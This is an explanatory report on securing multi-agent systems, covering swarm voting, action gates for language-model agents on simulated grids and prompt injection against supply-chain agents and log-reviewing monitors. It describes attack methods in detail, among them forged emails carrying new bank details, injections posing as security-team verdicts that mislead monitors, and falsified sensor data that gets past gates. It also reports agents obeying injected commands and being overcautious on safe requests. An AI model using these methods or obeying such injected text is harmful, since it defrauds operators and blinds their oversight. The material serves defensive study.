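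Random voters steadily lose influence because they are often wrong, but a coordinated group can keep its influence by voting honestly for months, then lie once at a moment it chooses. After each vote, an agent's new reputation is 0.9 times the old one, plus 0.1 if the vote was correct, so an agent with a perfect reputation of 1 would have to cast seven wrong votes in a row to fall below 0.5. The score also changes only after an investigation has established which votes were wrong, and by then the attack may be over.

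### Expelling and readmitting members

W-MSR limits the damage a liar can do without anyone having to identify it. *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017) counts this among W-MSR's main advantages. But the liar stays in the group and counts toward the number of liars the group can withstand. A group of ten that already contains three liars can't withstand a fourth. If it expels all three, the remaining seven can withstand two new ones. If it instead expels one honest member by mistake, the remaining nine still include three liars but can withstand only two.

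Zakir and colleagues had robots vote on which robots to expel. Each voter submits a list of suspects, and a program on the shared ledger removes any robot named on at least half the lists. New robots must contribute a set number of valid estimates before they can vote. In one set of simulations, the swarm began with 12 honest robots. Pairs of lying robots joined at intervals, and two more joined for every robot expelled.

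When newcomers could vote after one valid estimate, the liars voted out honest robots and took over. When newcomers needed ten valid estimates, liars at one point made up 80% of the swarm, but the newest liars could not vote yet. The liars' share fell below a third in the last 15 minutes, when no new liars were joining. The researchers also ran each of four set-ups once on eight physical robots, with similar results.

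Even the longer probation didn't prevent wrongful expulsions. Voters treated nearly identical estimates as a sign of collusion, but honest robots' estimates also become similar as they collect more data. Other honest robots looked like outliers because the white tiles were clustered, which skewed their readings. Expelling too many honest robots can stop the ledger from updating, which blocks further expulsions.

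Swarm Oracle reduces a robot's influence instead of expelling it. Pacheco and colleagues chose this because a robot with a dirty sensor looks the same as one that is lying, and a robot that recovers should be able to regain its reputation. An attacker can regain its reputation too, for example by waiting for the most reputable robots to report and copying them. The researchers suggest encrypting reports until voting closes, and barring robots with very low reputations until someone has repaired them. Singh and colleagues give each new agent half weight for its first 24 hours. Probation tests only behaviour, so an operator would also need to replace a compromised member's software and keys before readmitting it.

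### When every member runs the same software

All these bounds limit how many members an attacker may control, but they don't measure how likely an attacker is to exceed the limit. Suppose a group of ten can withstand three compromised members, and an attacker has a 1% chance of taking over each one. If the attempts are independent, the chance of taking over four or more is about 1 in 500,000. But if all ten run the same software and the attacker has a 1% chance of finding a usable flaw in it, the chance of losing all ten is 1 in 100.

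Voting can't help once no honest member is left to disagree. W-MSR fails earlier, when more members lie than *F* allows, and it may then discard the honest values as extremes. Singh and colleagues' gateways can all download new models from the same cloud service, so one poisoned update could compromise the whole group. A team of language-model agents has the same weakness if one injected text works on all of them.

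Running different software on different members makes them less likely to be compromised at the same time. Pacheco and colleagues want robots from several owners partly to avoid shared biases in design, manufacture and programming. Under the 3*f* + 1 bound, a group can survive the compromise of any one product only if each product runs on fewer than a third of its members. The group therefore needs at least four products that don't share a vulnerable component.

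A cheaper option is to stagger updates. An operator with 25 gateways could update eight at a time, leaving 17 on the old version to outvote any updated ones that misbehave. This would not catch a flaw that stays dormant until every gateway has the update.

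## Language-model agents operating simulated power grids

A language-model agent that helps run a power grid usually works alongside a conventional program that checks its proposals. That program is an action gate if it is separate from the agent and can block an action before it takes effect. The gate can still approve a dangerous action proposed by the agent, because both usually rely on the same data about the grid.

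### From request to proposal

Suppose an operator wants to take a line out of service for maintenance. The agent reads the grid's estimated state, picks a power-flow solver from its tools and runs it with the line removed. If the solver predicts an overload elsewhere, the agent might propose raising one generator's output and lowering another's, then run the solver again. It then submits the proposal to a gate or a person for approval.

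Rojas and colleagues recommend leaving all calculation to solvers. Under their rule, the system reports a number only if a trusted solver produced it and it passed a separate check. This makes the numbers more reliable but doesn't ensure that the agent finds a solution. In one of their case studies, an agent tried to remove limit violations in 39 simulated equipment outages. It removed all violations in 17 of them and cut the total across the 39 by 52%.

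Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, describe an agent for a digital twin of the Greek transmission grid. A digital twin is a software model of a physical system that runs on the system's own measurements. A control layer outside the language model enforces four rules:

- The model can use only tools on an approved list.
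- It can take only a limited number of steps per request.
- It needs an operator's approval for any action with side effects.
- Every number the operator sees must come directly from a solver or database.

All four rules held in 1,416 runs with four language models, including runs with hostile inputs. With the layer removed, one of these models went ahead without approval in all 45 runs that should have required it. The layer therefore controls what the agent may do, but the operator still has to judge whether an action is safe.

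### What control rooms use today

The California grid operator, CAISO, already uses language-model agents in its daily work. Khuhro reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that each night the agents review more than 500 requests for the next day's equipment outages in under eight minutes and flag anomalies. Staff see the evidence and make the final decision. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, which supplies the system, and gives processing times but no error rates. In *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, CAISO's account of the earlier pilot, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan also describe the AI's suggestions as advisory.

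Other organisations are at an earlier stage. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Amazon are testing AI tools for operators on scenarios in the laboratory's operations centre, according to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*. T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities* reports that utilities and suppliers are still developing a common way to assess AI before using it in critical grid operations. Research agents that propose switching or generation changes mostly work on simulated grids. For example, *Grid-Mind* (2026) describes an agent that studies the effects of connecting new equipment, but the paper leaves tests on real utility data to future work.

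### TwinGridShield: testing each action on a model

Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, describes a gate that calculates the physical effect of each proposed action. It works in four steps:

1. The agent submits one command from a fixed set: change a generator's output, open a line, disconnect some load or do nothing.
2. The gate checks the command's format, including whether the named equipment exists and the numbers are within the permitted range.
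3. It applies the command to a copy of the grid's current state and solves the DC power-flow equations.
4. It checks that the grid would stay connected, that every line and generator would stay within its limits, and that the command wouldn't disconnect too much load in total or at critical sites.

If the command passes, the gate sends it to the control system. If it fails, the gate blocks it and gives a human operator, or a separately certified controller, a list of the limits the command would have broken. The agent has no credentials for the equipment, so it can't bypass the gate. The gate doesn't need to detect a prompt injection, because it checks only the resulting command.

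In the three-bus grid used earlier, for example, bus 3 draws 30 megawatts, of which 20 arrive directly from bus 1 and 10 come through bus 2. If the agent proposes opening the direct line, all 30 megawatts must go through bus 2. The gate blocks the action if the two remaining lines are rated at 25 megawatts each.

Rafy tested the TwinGridShield gate on a simulated grid with 14 buses and 20 lines and transformers. A random program, rather than a language model, proposed unsafe actions 84% of the time in 500 trials that represented attacks and 6% of the time in 500 normal trials. The attack trials produced 421 unsafe commands. A format check released all of them, a filter that looks for suspicious phrases released 210, and TwinGridShield released none. TwinGridShield also refused no safe commands. Over all 1,000 trials, it refused 461 commands, of which 330 would have overloaded a line or transformer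 and 66 would have split the grid.

These perfect scores show that the program applies its rules correctly, but they are weak evidence of safety because Rafy used the same grid model to decide which commands were unsafe and to run the gate. A more informative test made the true grid differ from the gate's model. The gate approved 10% of unsafe commands when the true line ratings were 5% lower than modelled, and 30% when they were 20% lower. With errors of up to 20% in the measured loads, it approved only 5.6%, because errors at different buses partly cancelled out.

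Suppose the records for the three-bus grid give the two remaining lines ratings of 35 megawatts, but the lines can carry only 28. The gate would approve the command and both lines would overload. An attacker could cause the same result with coordinated false readings. If the true ratings were 25 megawatts, the readings could make bus 3 appear to draw only 20, and the gate would approve opening the line.

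### When the agent and its gate share false evidence

Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, tested what happens when someone corrupts the data used for both the agent's proposal and the gate's decision. The experiment concerned solar power on a distribution grid, the part of the network that supplies homes and businesses. Solar plants can push local voltages too high, so the operator caps their exports, and the agent handles requests to raise those caps. A request is safe if granting it keeps every voltage within 5% of its nominal value.

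The ordinary gate in the experiment estimates the present voltages, predicts how much the request will raise them and approves the request if the highest predicted voltage is within the limit. It also runs residual tests for bad data. The estimate depends on readings that the solar plants send through their suppliers' cloud services, a few SCADA sensors, load forecasts and the utility's records of its equipment. The cloud services are a realistic target. Xia cites a 2025 study that disclosed 46 vulnerabilities in the inverters and cloud platforms of three major vendors.

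Distribution grids have few of the surplus measurements that residual tests need. In Xia's system, changing a typical solar plant's reported power by 100 kilowatts moved the estimator's fitted value by about 99 kilowatts, leaving only about 1 kilowatt in that reading's residual. An attacker who controls the solar data can therefore shift the voltage estimate a long way without setting off an alarm.

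Xia simulated a network with 123 buses and 26 solar plants, and gave the gates a separate model built from the operator's records. Only a separate evaluation program had access to the true voltages. All 1,654 test cases were deliberately difficult, with requests that would bring the highest voltage to between 1.04 and 1.065 times nominal. With no corruption, the ordinary gate approved 3% of the unsafe requests and refused 3% of the safe ones. When the attacker falsified the solar data, the gate approved 95% of the unsafe requests.

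### Adding independent evidence

Xia's alternative gate reads four smart meters, which report voltages through a channel that the attacker is assumed not to control. It then adds the predicted rise to each reading and refuses the request if any total exceeds the limit:

measured voltage + predicted rise ≤ 1.05

Suppose the true voltage at one customer is 1.042 and the request would raise it by 0.012, to 1.054. The attacker lowers the estimate to 1.037, so the ordinary gate predicts 1.049 and approves. A smart meter reads 1.042. If the gate only compared this reading with the estimate, the difference of 0.005 would be less than twice the meter's typical error, so the gate would probably raise no alarm. When the gate adds the 0.012 rise to the meter reading, it gets 1.054 and refuses the request.

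The new gate reads the meters where the request should raise the voltage most. If it read those with the highest estimated voltages instead, the attacker could lower the estimate at a vulnerable point so that the gate never checked it. In the tests, choosing meters by estimated voltage increased approvals of unsafe requests from 3% to 15%.

The gate also checks for errors in the utility's records with a probe, which grants a quarter or half of the request and compares the actual change in voltage with the predicted one. The table compares several gates on unsafe requests with false solar data, on unsafe requests where the records put a solar plant on the wrong phase (one of the three sets of wires in the network), and on safe requests without corruption.

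| Gate | Unsafe approved, false solar data | Unsafe approved, wrong phase | Safe refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gate with bad-data tests | 95% | 42% | 3% |
| Ordinary gate with a 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 13% | 51% |
| Ordinary gate with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 0% | 100% |
| Rise added to repeat readings from the solar plants | 82% | 29% | 18% |
| Smart meters compared with the estimate | 58% | 40% | 4% |
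| Rise added to smart-meter readings | 3% | 28% | 21% |
| Rise added to smart-meter readings, plus probe | 3% | 12% | 22% |

All the safe requests lay within 1% of the limit, so the new gate's refusal rate for them may not be typical. If it were, it would be a serious drawback. Without the probe, the gate refused 56% of the safe requests closest to the limit and about 1% of those furthest from it. An operator could therefore reserve the extra check for requests near the limit.

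Xia also tried giving the same four readings to the state estimator as additional measurements. With both gates set to refuse about the same share of safe requests, the estimator-based gate approved 32% of unsafe requests under attack, compared with 8% for the direct check. The estimator treated the true and false readings as similarly accurate, so the true ones removed only about a sixth of the false shift. Giving all the solar data much less weight reduced the share of unsafe requests approved from 32% to 10%, but this requires the operator to decide in advance which source to distrust.

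### What remains undetected

The independent readings protect the gate's measurement of the voltage level, but the gate still has to predict how much a request would raise it. Xia tested the gate against an attacker that knew its design, and the attacker found a weakness in this prediction. The gate's model used each plant's reported output to calculate how much more the plant could export. If a plant falsely reported that it was already near full power, the model predicted too small a rise. This attack got 87% of unsafe requests past the new gate.

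Xia corrected the gate by calculating the rise from the caps the operator had set, which the attacker couldn't falsify. An attack aimed at the corrected gate still got 20% of unsafe requests approved, compared with 78% for the gate that put the meter readings into the estimator. Most of the unsafe requests that were still approved would exceed the limit only slightly. The corrected gate approved 1.7% of requests that would exceed it by more than 0.5%.

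Incorrect phase records are harder to deal with because the smart meters' phase labels come from the same records. The meters are independent of the solar plants' cloud services but not of the utility's database. The probe helps but still misses some cases. In most of these, the gate had granted only a quarter of the request, and the unexpected change was hard to distinguish from meter noise. Reading more meters reduces the risk from false solar data but leads to more refusals. With 16 meters, the gate approved 0.2% of unsafe requests under the original attack and refused 37% of safe ones.

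### Claude agents with and without the gate

The tests described so far sent every gate the same requests and did not use a language model. Xia then had three Claude models (Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5) decide on requests and gave them tools to run the estimator, predict a request's effect and read smart meters. A simple script that trusted the estimate approved every unsafe request under false solar data. The Claude agents caused no violations in 174 such trials. They usually read the smart meters without being told to, noticed the discrepancy and reduced, refused or escalated the request.

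But nothing required the agents to check. When the data included a note saying that verification was unnecessary, Haiku approved two of 29 unsafe requests without reading a meter, Sonnet approved one after reading meters in the wrong places, and Opus approved none. With incorrect phase records, Haiku caused four violations in 23 unsafe requests, Sonnet caused one, and Opus caused none. When Xia applied the new gate to the agents' decisions, it removed seven of the eight violations across both tests.

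The agents were cautious even when requests were safe and uncorrupted, releasing only 68–76% of the solar power requested, compared with 96% for the trusting script behind the new gate. At least on this task, a simple script with a good gate was therefore more useful than a careful agent without one.

In another experiment, Xia offered the gate to Haiku and Sonnet as a tool. Haiku used it in 93% of trials and Sonnet in all of them. Requiring the gate's approval didn't reduce violations, because nearly all the remaining ones came from requests the gate had wrongly approved. For a script that never called the gate, the requirement prevented all 72 violations but also blocked every safe request. A compromised agent may behave more like that script than like a careful Claude model, so the operator needs a gate the agent can't skip.

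### Tracing drift through a chain of agents

A gate that blocks an action doesn't necessarily identify which agent caused the problem. In Bahi and Masrur's simulated grid, one agent forecasts demand and renewable output, a second estimates voltages, and a third, a very small language model, sets battery power and limits renewable generation. An error in the forecast can pass through the voltage estimate into the final command. They inserted errors such as wrong units, swapped values and slow drifts, but did not simulate an attacker.

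GridAnchor compares the three agents' messages with the measurements and a model of the grid. If it flags a forecast, it substitutes the last value that passed the check and reruns the later agents. If the final command still looks wrong, it calculates the smallest change that should bring the voltages within limits.

GridAnchor identified the agent where the error began in 82% of the affected steps. Choosing the first flagged agent in the chain was correct in only 65%, because an error in a later agent's message can also make earlier messages look inconsistent.

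GridAnchor was poor at detecting drift. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it flagged 27% of messages with drifts as large as eight times the normal error. A simpler method, which recomputes the forecasts and estimates with five separately trained models, flagged all of them. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the researchers had trained GridAnchor to ignore errors too small to matter, and only 27% of the drifted messages contained a larger error. More worryingly, GridAnchor's ability to detect drift varied greatly between training runs. An attacker who compromises one agent could exploit poor drift detection by changing the agent's output slowly.

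In the simulation, GridAnchor kept every voltage within limits on 16 test days, whereas the unprotected agents left 0.07% of voltages outside them. But two conventional detectors with the same repair procedure did nearly as well, so much of the benefit may come from that procedure.

### Hostile dialogue in a nuclear simulation

An attacker can also try to sway the agents' judgment through conversation. In *NRT-Bench*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) had teams of five language-model agents run a simulated nuclear plant while an attacker sent them messages over several turns. An attack succeeded if the plant lost one of six critical safety functions.

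The researchers replayed the same 149 recorded attacks against teams built on four different models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Between 8.7% and 12.1% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model. A third of the 149 attacks succeeded against at least one team, but none succeeded against all four. This supports using different models to check one another, although an attacker who knew about this could design messages to work on several models.

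Extra safeguards didn't help every model. In one configuration, adding an AI safety adviser reduced successful attacks on the GPT team from 21% to 1% but increased them on the Claude team from 33% to 43%. The adviser ran on the same model as the rest of its team, and the Claude version approved many requests that the GPT version vetoed. Lee and colleagues caution that the largest differences come from a single configuration and need to be replicated.

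### What simulations can establish about a real control room

A simulation can reveal a gap in a defence if the attacker's assumed access is realistic. Xia's tests show that a gate with a correct power-flow solver can approve dangerous actions when its data is false. They also allow a fair comparison between gates, because each was tested with the same requests and meter errors.

The percentages don't apply directly to a working grid. Xia's 95% is for requests near the voltage limit while an attacker controls all the solar data, and how often that happens in practice is unknown. The tests also used snapshots of a steady grid, but real smart-meter readings can take minutes to arrive, and conditions may change in the meantime. NRT-Bench uses a simplified text simulation of a plant and replaces the human approver with fixed rules, so its results can't show whether a real supervisor would have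 stopped the attacks.

Language-model agents also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them. *Failure Modes in LLM Agents for Safety-Critical Procedural Control* tested agents on a 26-step procedure for restarting a simulated reactor. A single agent completed 66% of the procedure on average, and a team of agents completed 78%. Researchers who test attacks therefore also need to run the agents without attacks, or they may count ordinary errors as successful attacks.

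A utility could measure how often a gate refuses safe actions by running it on live data with its decisions disconnected from the equipment. To measure how many unsafe actions the gate approves, the utility would also need to stage attacks, which it could do safely only in a simulator or on an isolated test grid.

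## Supply-chain agents hijacked by the documents they read

Unlike a grid agent, which works mostly with measurements, a supply-chain agent works mostly with documents that other companies write. It may read a supplier's quotation, an inspector's notes or a shipping manifest, then fill in a customs form or approve a payment. Anyone who can get a document into that process can attempt prompt injection by planting text in it that the agent may obey.

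### Why a model obeys a document

A language model receives a single stream of text, in which markers label each part with a role, such as user request or tool output. Developers train models to obey the user and to treat tool output, which includes documents, only as information. But this behavior is learned, and no separate mechanism stops a document from influencing what the model does next. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 78 papers and traces the vulnerability to this lack of separation between trusted and untrusted inputs.

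Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, studied how models tell the roles apart. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to estimate from a model's internal activity which role it assigns to each piece of text. The training passages differed only in their role markers, so the probes could learn only the markers' effect. They then applied the probes to a conversation that included some of the model's own reasoning, and found that the style of the text mattered far more than its markers. On average, the probes gave the reasoning passages an 85% probability of being the model's reasoning with the correct markers, 83% without markers, and 85% with the whole conversation marked as user text.

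In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least role confusion to 70% where they measured the most. An agent can therefore treat a sentence in a specification as an instruction from its operator if the sentence is phrased the way an operator would phrase it.

### 3,000 injections into industrial documents

In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) measured how often injection works on industrial paperwork. They created synthetic documents for six tasks and had five language models turn them into structured records. The injections were meant to make the model ignore part of its task, leave out required information, falsify a fact, break the required format or leak something confidential. Of 3,000 injections, 1,953 (65.1%) succeeded.

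| Task | Source document | Injections that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Standard product record | Industrial datasheet | 70.4% |
| Quality-inspection report | Inspector's notes and defect codes | 70.4% |
| Chemical hazard summary | Supplier's safety data sheet | 64.0% |
| Maintenance work order | Sensor logs and technician's notes | 64.0% |
| Procurement record | Vendor's quotation | 62.8% |
| Customs classification | Shipping manifest | 59.0% |

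The choice of model affected the success rate much more than the type of document. Injections succeeded in 89.7% of trials with Qwen2.5-7B, 85.5% with Llama 3.1 8B, 83.8% with Mistral 7B, 55.8% with GPT-4o and 10.7% with Claude Sonnet. The first three are small, older models that a company can run on its own computers. Without them, the average would have been about 33%. The paper lists the Claude model as version 4.6 in its methods and as version 5 in its results.

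The overall figure also includes attacks that a supplier who controls only the document couldn't carry out. In half of the trials, Watson and colleagues added the injection to the end of the prompt. These injections succeeded 73.2% of the time, compared with 57.0% for those hidden in the document.

Falsification was the most successful type of injection in every task, with success rates from 74% in procurement to 97% in maintenance. It worked in every trial with GPT-4o and in 45% of trials with Claude, against which the other types almost never worked. The researchers suggest that a request to correct a fact looks like normal work, unlike a request to ignore instructions. In quality inspection, injections that told the model to leave something out succeeded 78% of the time, so a supplier might use one to keep a defect out of the report.

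Noticing an injection didn't always prevent harm. In one procurement trial, Claude ignored a false price, used the real total of $11,040 and recorded the attempt in a compliance field. In another, it flagged a confidential reference number that looked out of place, but repeated the number in its warning.

A program judged whether each attack succeeded by searching the output for known signs of the injection, and nobody checked whether the models' records were correct when there was no attack. The study also didn't test whether a customs officer or a later program would have caught the false entry.

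### False facts without a new instruction

An attacker can mislead an agent without giving it a new task, by forging data that the agent has reason to trust. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*. In an email, for example, the mail service fills in the sender's address, but the sender writes the body. An attacker can include text in the body that is laid out like a second email from a trusted colleague. The mail software treats all of it as body text, but the model may read it as two emails. The imitation doesn't have to be exact, because a language model interprets layout approximately.

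Suppose a freight company's agent has to pay a carrier's invoice. A stranger could send it an email that appears to contain a message from the carrier with new bank details. If the agent used those details, it would pay the right invoice for the right amount, but to the wrong account.

Against an agent built on GPT-5.2, ordinary injected instructions succeeded in 0.2% of 935 attacks, while forged data succeeded in 49.1% of 108 attacks. The tests simulated email, banking, travel and office work, not logistics. A filter on incoming text detected none of the 108 forgeries. An AI judge that checked whether each action fitted the user's request passed 94 of the forgeries because the actions did fit. It flagged the other 14 but gave the right reason for only one.

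Some defences worked better, at very different costs:

| Defence | Forged-data attacks that succeeded | Normal tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random codes in field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Rules limiting the agent's tool calls | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| Strict tracking of where each value came from | 0% | 36.5% |

Random codes help because an outsider can't guess what a genuine field name looks like. They still failed when the agent processed a whole list. When it added up all the transactions, for example, it included the forged entry in the total. A false line in a cargo manifest could have the same effect. Strict tracking stopped every attack by restricting what the agent could do with untrusted data, but the agent then completed fewer than half as many normal tasks.

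Human approval may not help either. Choi and colleagues also attacked coding agents that review software changes, making it appear that the agents had already inspected a harmless version. The agents asked the user for approval before accepting the change, but based their explanation on the forged inspection. *FORGE* (2026) describes a related attack that corrupts the evidence research agents use to plan their work and draw conclusions.

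Watson and colleagues recommend comparing important facts across several sources. The freight company could require every payment to match its own register of suppliers' accounts, which no incoming email can change. Like the action gates on simulated grids, this check works only if the attacker can't alter the evidence it uses.

### Filters on incoming text

A filter examines each document before the agent reads it and blocks or removes anything that resembles an injection. Many filters are small classifiers trained on examples of attacks. Researchers have usually tested them with a fixed set of attack texts, but a real attacker can rewrite a text that the filter catches.

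*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that automates this rewriting. It first records how often each of a set of known attacks succeeds. A language model then uses the results to suggest why some attempts failed and write a new version, which the benchmark tries on the protected agent. It repeats this six times. The simulated attacker can see only whether an attack worked, not which defence the agent uses.

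On an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, the filter PIGuard stopped every fixed attack, but 28.0% of adaptive attacks succeeded. Switching from fixed to adaptive attacks also raised the success rate from 12.6% to 33.4% against DataFilter, another filter, and from 7.2% to 15.4% against ProtectAI, a third. PIGuard did better on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where 4.6% of adaptive attacks succeeded. A low attack success rate may also be due to the model rather than the filter, since only 0.3% of fixed attacks succeeded on Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence.

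Filters also remove text that the agent needs. PIGuard and ProtectAI lowered the completion rate for normal tasks by a quarter to a half on every model. This could be a particular problem in logistics, where documents contain legitimate instructions, such as keeping a container below a certain temperature or notifying the recipient before delivery. Wang and colleagues found that many defences look effective because standard tests rarely require the agent to act on what it reads. They tested eight defences on tasks that do require this, and none combined security, usefulness and speed.

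How precisely the operator specifies the task also matters. With PIGuard in place, adaptive attacks succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the user specified the action and all its details, but in 54.2% when the user left the choice of action to the document. An agent told to copy six named fields from a manifest should therefore be safer than one told to do whatever the shipment requires.

A document's format can also hide an injection from a filter. Shah (2026) planted 32 injections in cloud-computing logs in *LogJack*. Google's filter caught none of them and Microsoft's caught one, although both detected the same texts without the surrounding log. Business documents full of codes and reference numbers might hide injections in a similar way.

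Defences that limit the agent's actions worked better in Ma and colleagues' tests. Progent restricts tool calls to those the user's request should need, and ROPE checks where the values in a sensitive action came from. With either defence, attacks succeeded at most 11% of the time, however vague the request, and normal usefulness fell by no more than seven percentage points.

### Comparing an agent's internal state with normal

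If an injection gets past the filter, it may still show in the model's activations, the lists of numbers with which the model represents text internally. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, developed a detector called AcMAS that looks there. It works in four steps:

1. The operator runs the agents on about 100 tasks known to be free of attacks. For each response, the detector records the activations in the model's final layer at the last piece of text generated.
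2. It scales each of these lists to length 1 and averages them. The average, *μ*, is the reference for normal behaviour.
3. For each new response, it measures how far the activations *h* are from the reference.
4. It raises an alarm if the distance exceeds 0.12.

The measure is cosine distance:

distance = 1 − (*h* · *μ*) / (|*h*| |*μ*|)

The distance depends only on the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows. It is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles, so a threshold of 0.12 allows an angle of up to about 28 degrees. If each list had only two numbers, with *μ* = (1, 0) and *h* = (0.8, 0.6), the distance would be 0.2 and the detector would raise an alarm.

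In tests with five sets of attacks, AcMAS detected 92–95% of compromised agents, with a false-alarm rate of 4–7%. It added about three milliseconds to each response. Xu and colleagues chose the detection threshold using labelled examples of normal and compromised agents. Lowering the threshold to 0.08 raised the false-alarm rate to 12%, and raising it to 0.16 made AcMAS miss 15% of compromised agents.

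If 1 response in 1,000 came from a compromised agent, a false-alarm rate of 5% would mean that only about 2% of alarms were genuine. The detection rate may also overstate how well AcMAS would detect agents hijacked by documents. In the paper's printed example of memory poisoning, the compromised agents had a different system prompt (the standing instructions that open every conversation) from the normal agents, and that prompt told them to convince the others of their answer. AcMAS may have partly detected the different prompt, but an agent hijacked by a document would keep its usual one.

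The reference is only valid for the kind of work it was built from. When the researchers built it from general-knowledge questions and then gave the agents tasks that used external tools, the false-alarm rate was 100%. It fell to 16% after they added 200 normal examples of the new work, and to 7% after 300. They suggest instead discarding the old reference and building a new one, for which 50–100 examples should be enough. An operator who moves an agent from customs forms to inspection reports should expect to collect new examples.

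For teams that work in rounds, AcMAS also updates the reference. Each new reference is 70% the old one and 30% the average of the agents it has just judged normal. If one of five agents judged normal is hijacked, it supplies 6% of the new reference, and about 17% after five such rounds. The detector then gradually learns to accept the attack, as water-plant detectors can when they update during a long attack. But turning updates off lowered the F1 score from 0.95 to 0.87 in one test. The tests didn't include an attacker who slowly shifts the activations on purpose.

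AcMAS also needs access to the model's activations. An operator has that access with an open-weight model run on its own computers, but usually not with a commercial model used over the internet. In the document experiment, the open models needed protection most.

### How one agent misleads a team

In a team of agents, one agent's output becomes another's input. In an example from Xu and colleagues, three agents work out which country the author of *The Lord of the Rings* was born in. The first names Tolkien, the second looks up his birthplace and the third identifies the country. An attacker plants a false birthplace in the second agent's memory, and the third agent gives the wrong country even though nobody has tampered with that agent.

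The bounds on how many robots sending false information a group can withstand are hard to apply to supply-chain agents, because one hijacked language-model agent can persuade uncompromised ones to repeat its error.

The layout of a team of agents affects how far an error spreads. In *PropGuard*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) injected prompts into teams answering multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects. Without a defence, 40.7% of the attacks succeeded when the agents worked in a chain, and 55.0% succeeded when they worked in a star.

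Detectors that examine the messages between agents usually treat the team as a network and look for members whose messages stand out. In Xu and colleagues' tests, one of these detectors, G-Safeguard, had a false-alarm rate of 20–26% when agents worked in fixed rounds and 45–50% when each agent worked whenever it had something to do. Supply-chain agents are more likely to work the second way, because documents arrive at irregular times. Defences can also make attacks more likely to succeed. When Yan and colleagues tested agents answering mathematics questions in a chain, 24.7% of attacks succeeded with no defence and 38–41% with three of the defences they compared.

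Averaging can hide a hijacked agent. Suppose ten agents estimate the customs value of a cargo and the team uses the mean. If nine say $100,000 and the hijacked one says $60,000, the mean is $96,000, and a difference that small could pass for ordinary disagreement. A detector that averages its suspicion scores over the team has the same problem, because nine scores of 0.1 and one of 0.9 average 0.18.

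Raising an alarm whenever any single agent looks suspicious produces more false alarms. If each of ten agents independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm in each round, about 40% of rounds will have at least one.

Checking individual contributions also takes effort. *Lie Rarely, Lie Big* (2026) models robots that measure a region and pool their readings into one map. A robot can spend effort remeasuring a neighbour's square. The paper argues that the effort this takes and the layout of the network determine how much damage a compromised robot can do before the others notice. A purchasing team has a similar choice between rereading every quotation and checking a few.

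An attacker can also split an attack among several agents so that no single agent looks suspicious. Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, hid encrypted fragments of a malicious program in several tools used by different agents. A later step outside the team assembled and ran them. A detector that read the whole record of the run so far flagged 99.5% of the successful attacks, typically with twelve steps remaining, and raised false alarms on about 1% of clean runs. It did much better than the message-based detectors, but this attack left a specific trace that a false price or birthplace would not.

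### When the monitor reads the attacker's text

If an operator has another language model review the agents' logs, an attacker can use the logs to give that model instructions. The system automatically logs text that outsiders send, including web addresses and attempted usernames, so the attacker doesn't need to break into anything.

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) had GPT-4o-mini review synthetic security logs whose malicious entries also contained injected text. Text written as if it came from the security team often made the model label a malicious entry harmless, while crude commands to ignore previous instructions never did. When the model had to write a summary, the most effective injection imitated the end of the log followed by an official verdict.

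| Protection | Malicious entries labelled harmless after a false claim of authority | Summaries misled by an imitated verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% |
| Telling the model that log fields are untrusted | 15% | 75% |
| The same, plus removing suspicious keywords | 22% | 27% |
| The same warning, plus a fixed set of permitted outputs | 33% | 38% |

Each percentage comes from 120 malicious entries, so differences of less than about 9 points may be due to chance. The misled summaries mostly left out the attack or played it down. Without protection, none explicitly called it harmless, so a program that only searched for a "harmless" label would have missed the problem. The study used one small, older model, and newer models may resist better.

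Models vary widely in how often they follow instructions injected into the material they read. Shah asked eight models to investigate faults in cloud systems and gave them tools to fix what they found. The logs contained injected text disguised as repair instructions. Llama 3.3 70B issued the attacker's exact command in 86.2% of trials, GPT-4o in 52.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. The test software intercepted the commands, so none took effect.

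Claude Sonnet flagged the injection in 72% of trials but issued some other dangerous command in 19%. It issued no dangerous commands on ten logs without injections, so the attacker's text probably influenced it. Claude Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands in 16% of trials with injections and 18% of trials without them, so its errors may have had little to do with the attack.

When Shah told the models to report their findings and not to fix anything, seven of the eight followed the injected command in less than 2% of trials, but Llama followed it in 30%. An operator can remove this risk by giving the monitor only read-only tools. The monitor could still write a misleading report, so it shouldn't be the only check. A conventional program that compares payments with the supplier register, for example, doesn't interpret text, so injected instructions can't stop it from raising an alarm.

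### Quarantine, memory and rework

Once an operator has identified a hijacked agent, the first step is to quarantine it by blocking it from sending messages or using tools. In tests on simulated teams, quarantine reduces successful attacks but can stop the team's work. Xu and colleagues compared two responses to the same AcMAS alarms, on questions that five specialised agents had to answer together. When they isolated the flagged agents, the team finished 68% of its tasks and 15% of attacks succeeded. When they instead corrected the agents' activations, the team finished 98% of its tasks and 5% of attacks succeeded.

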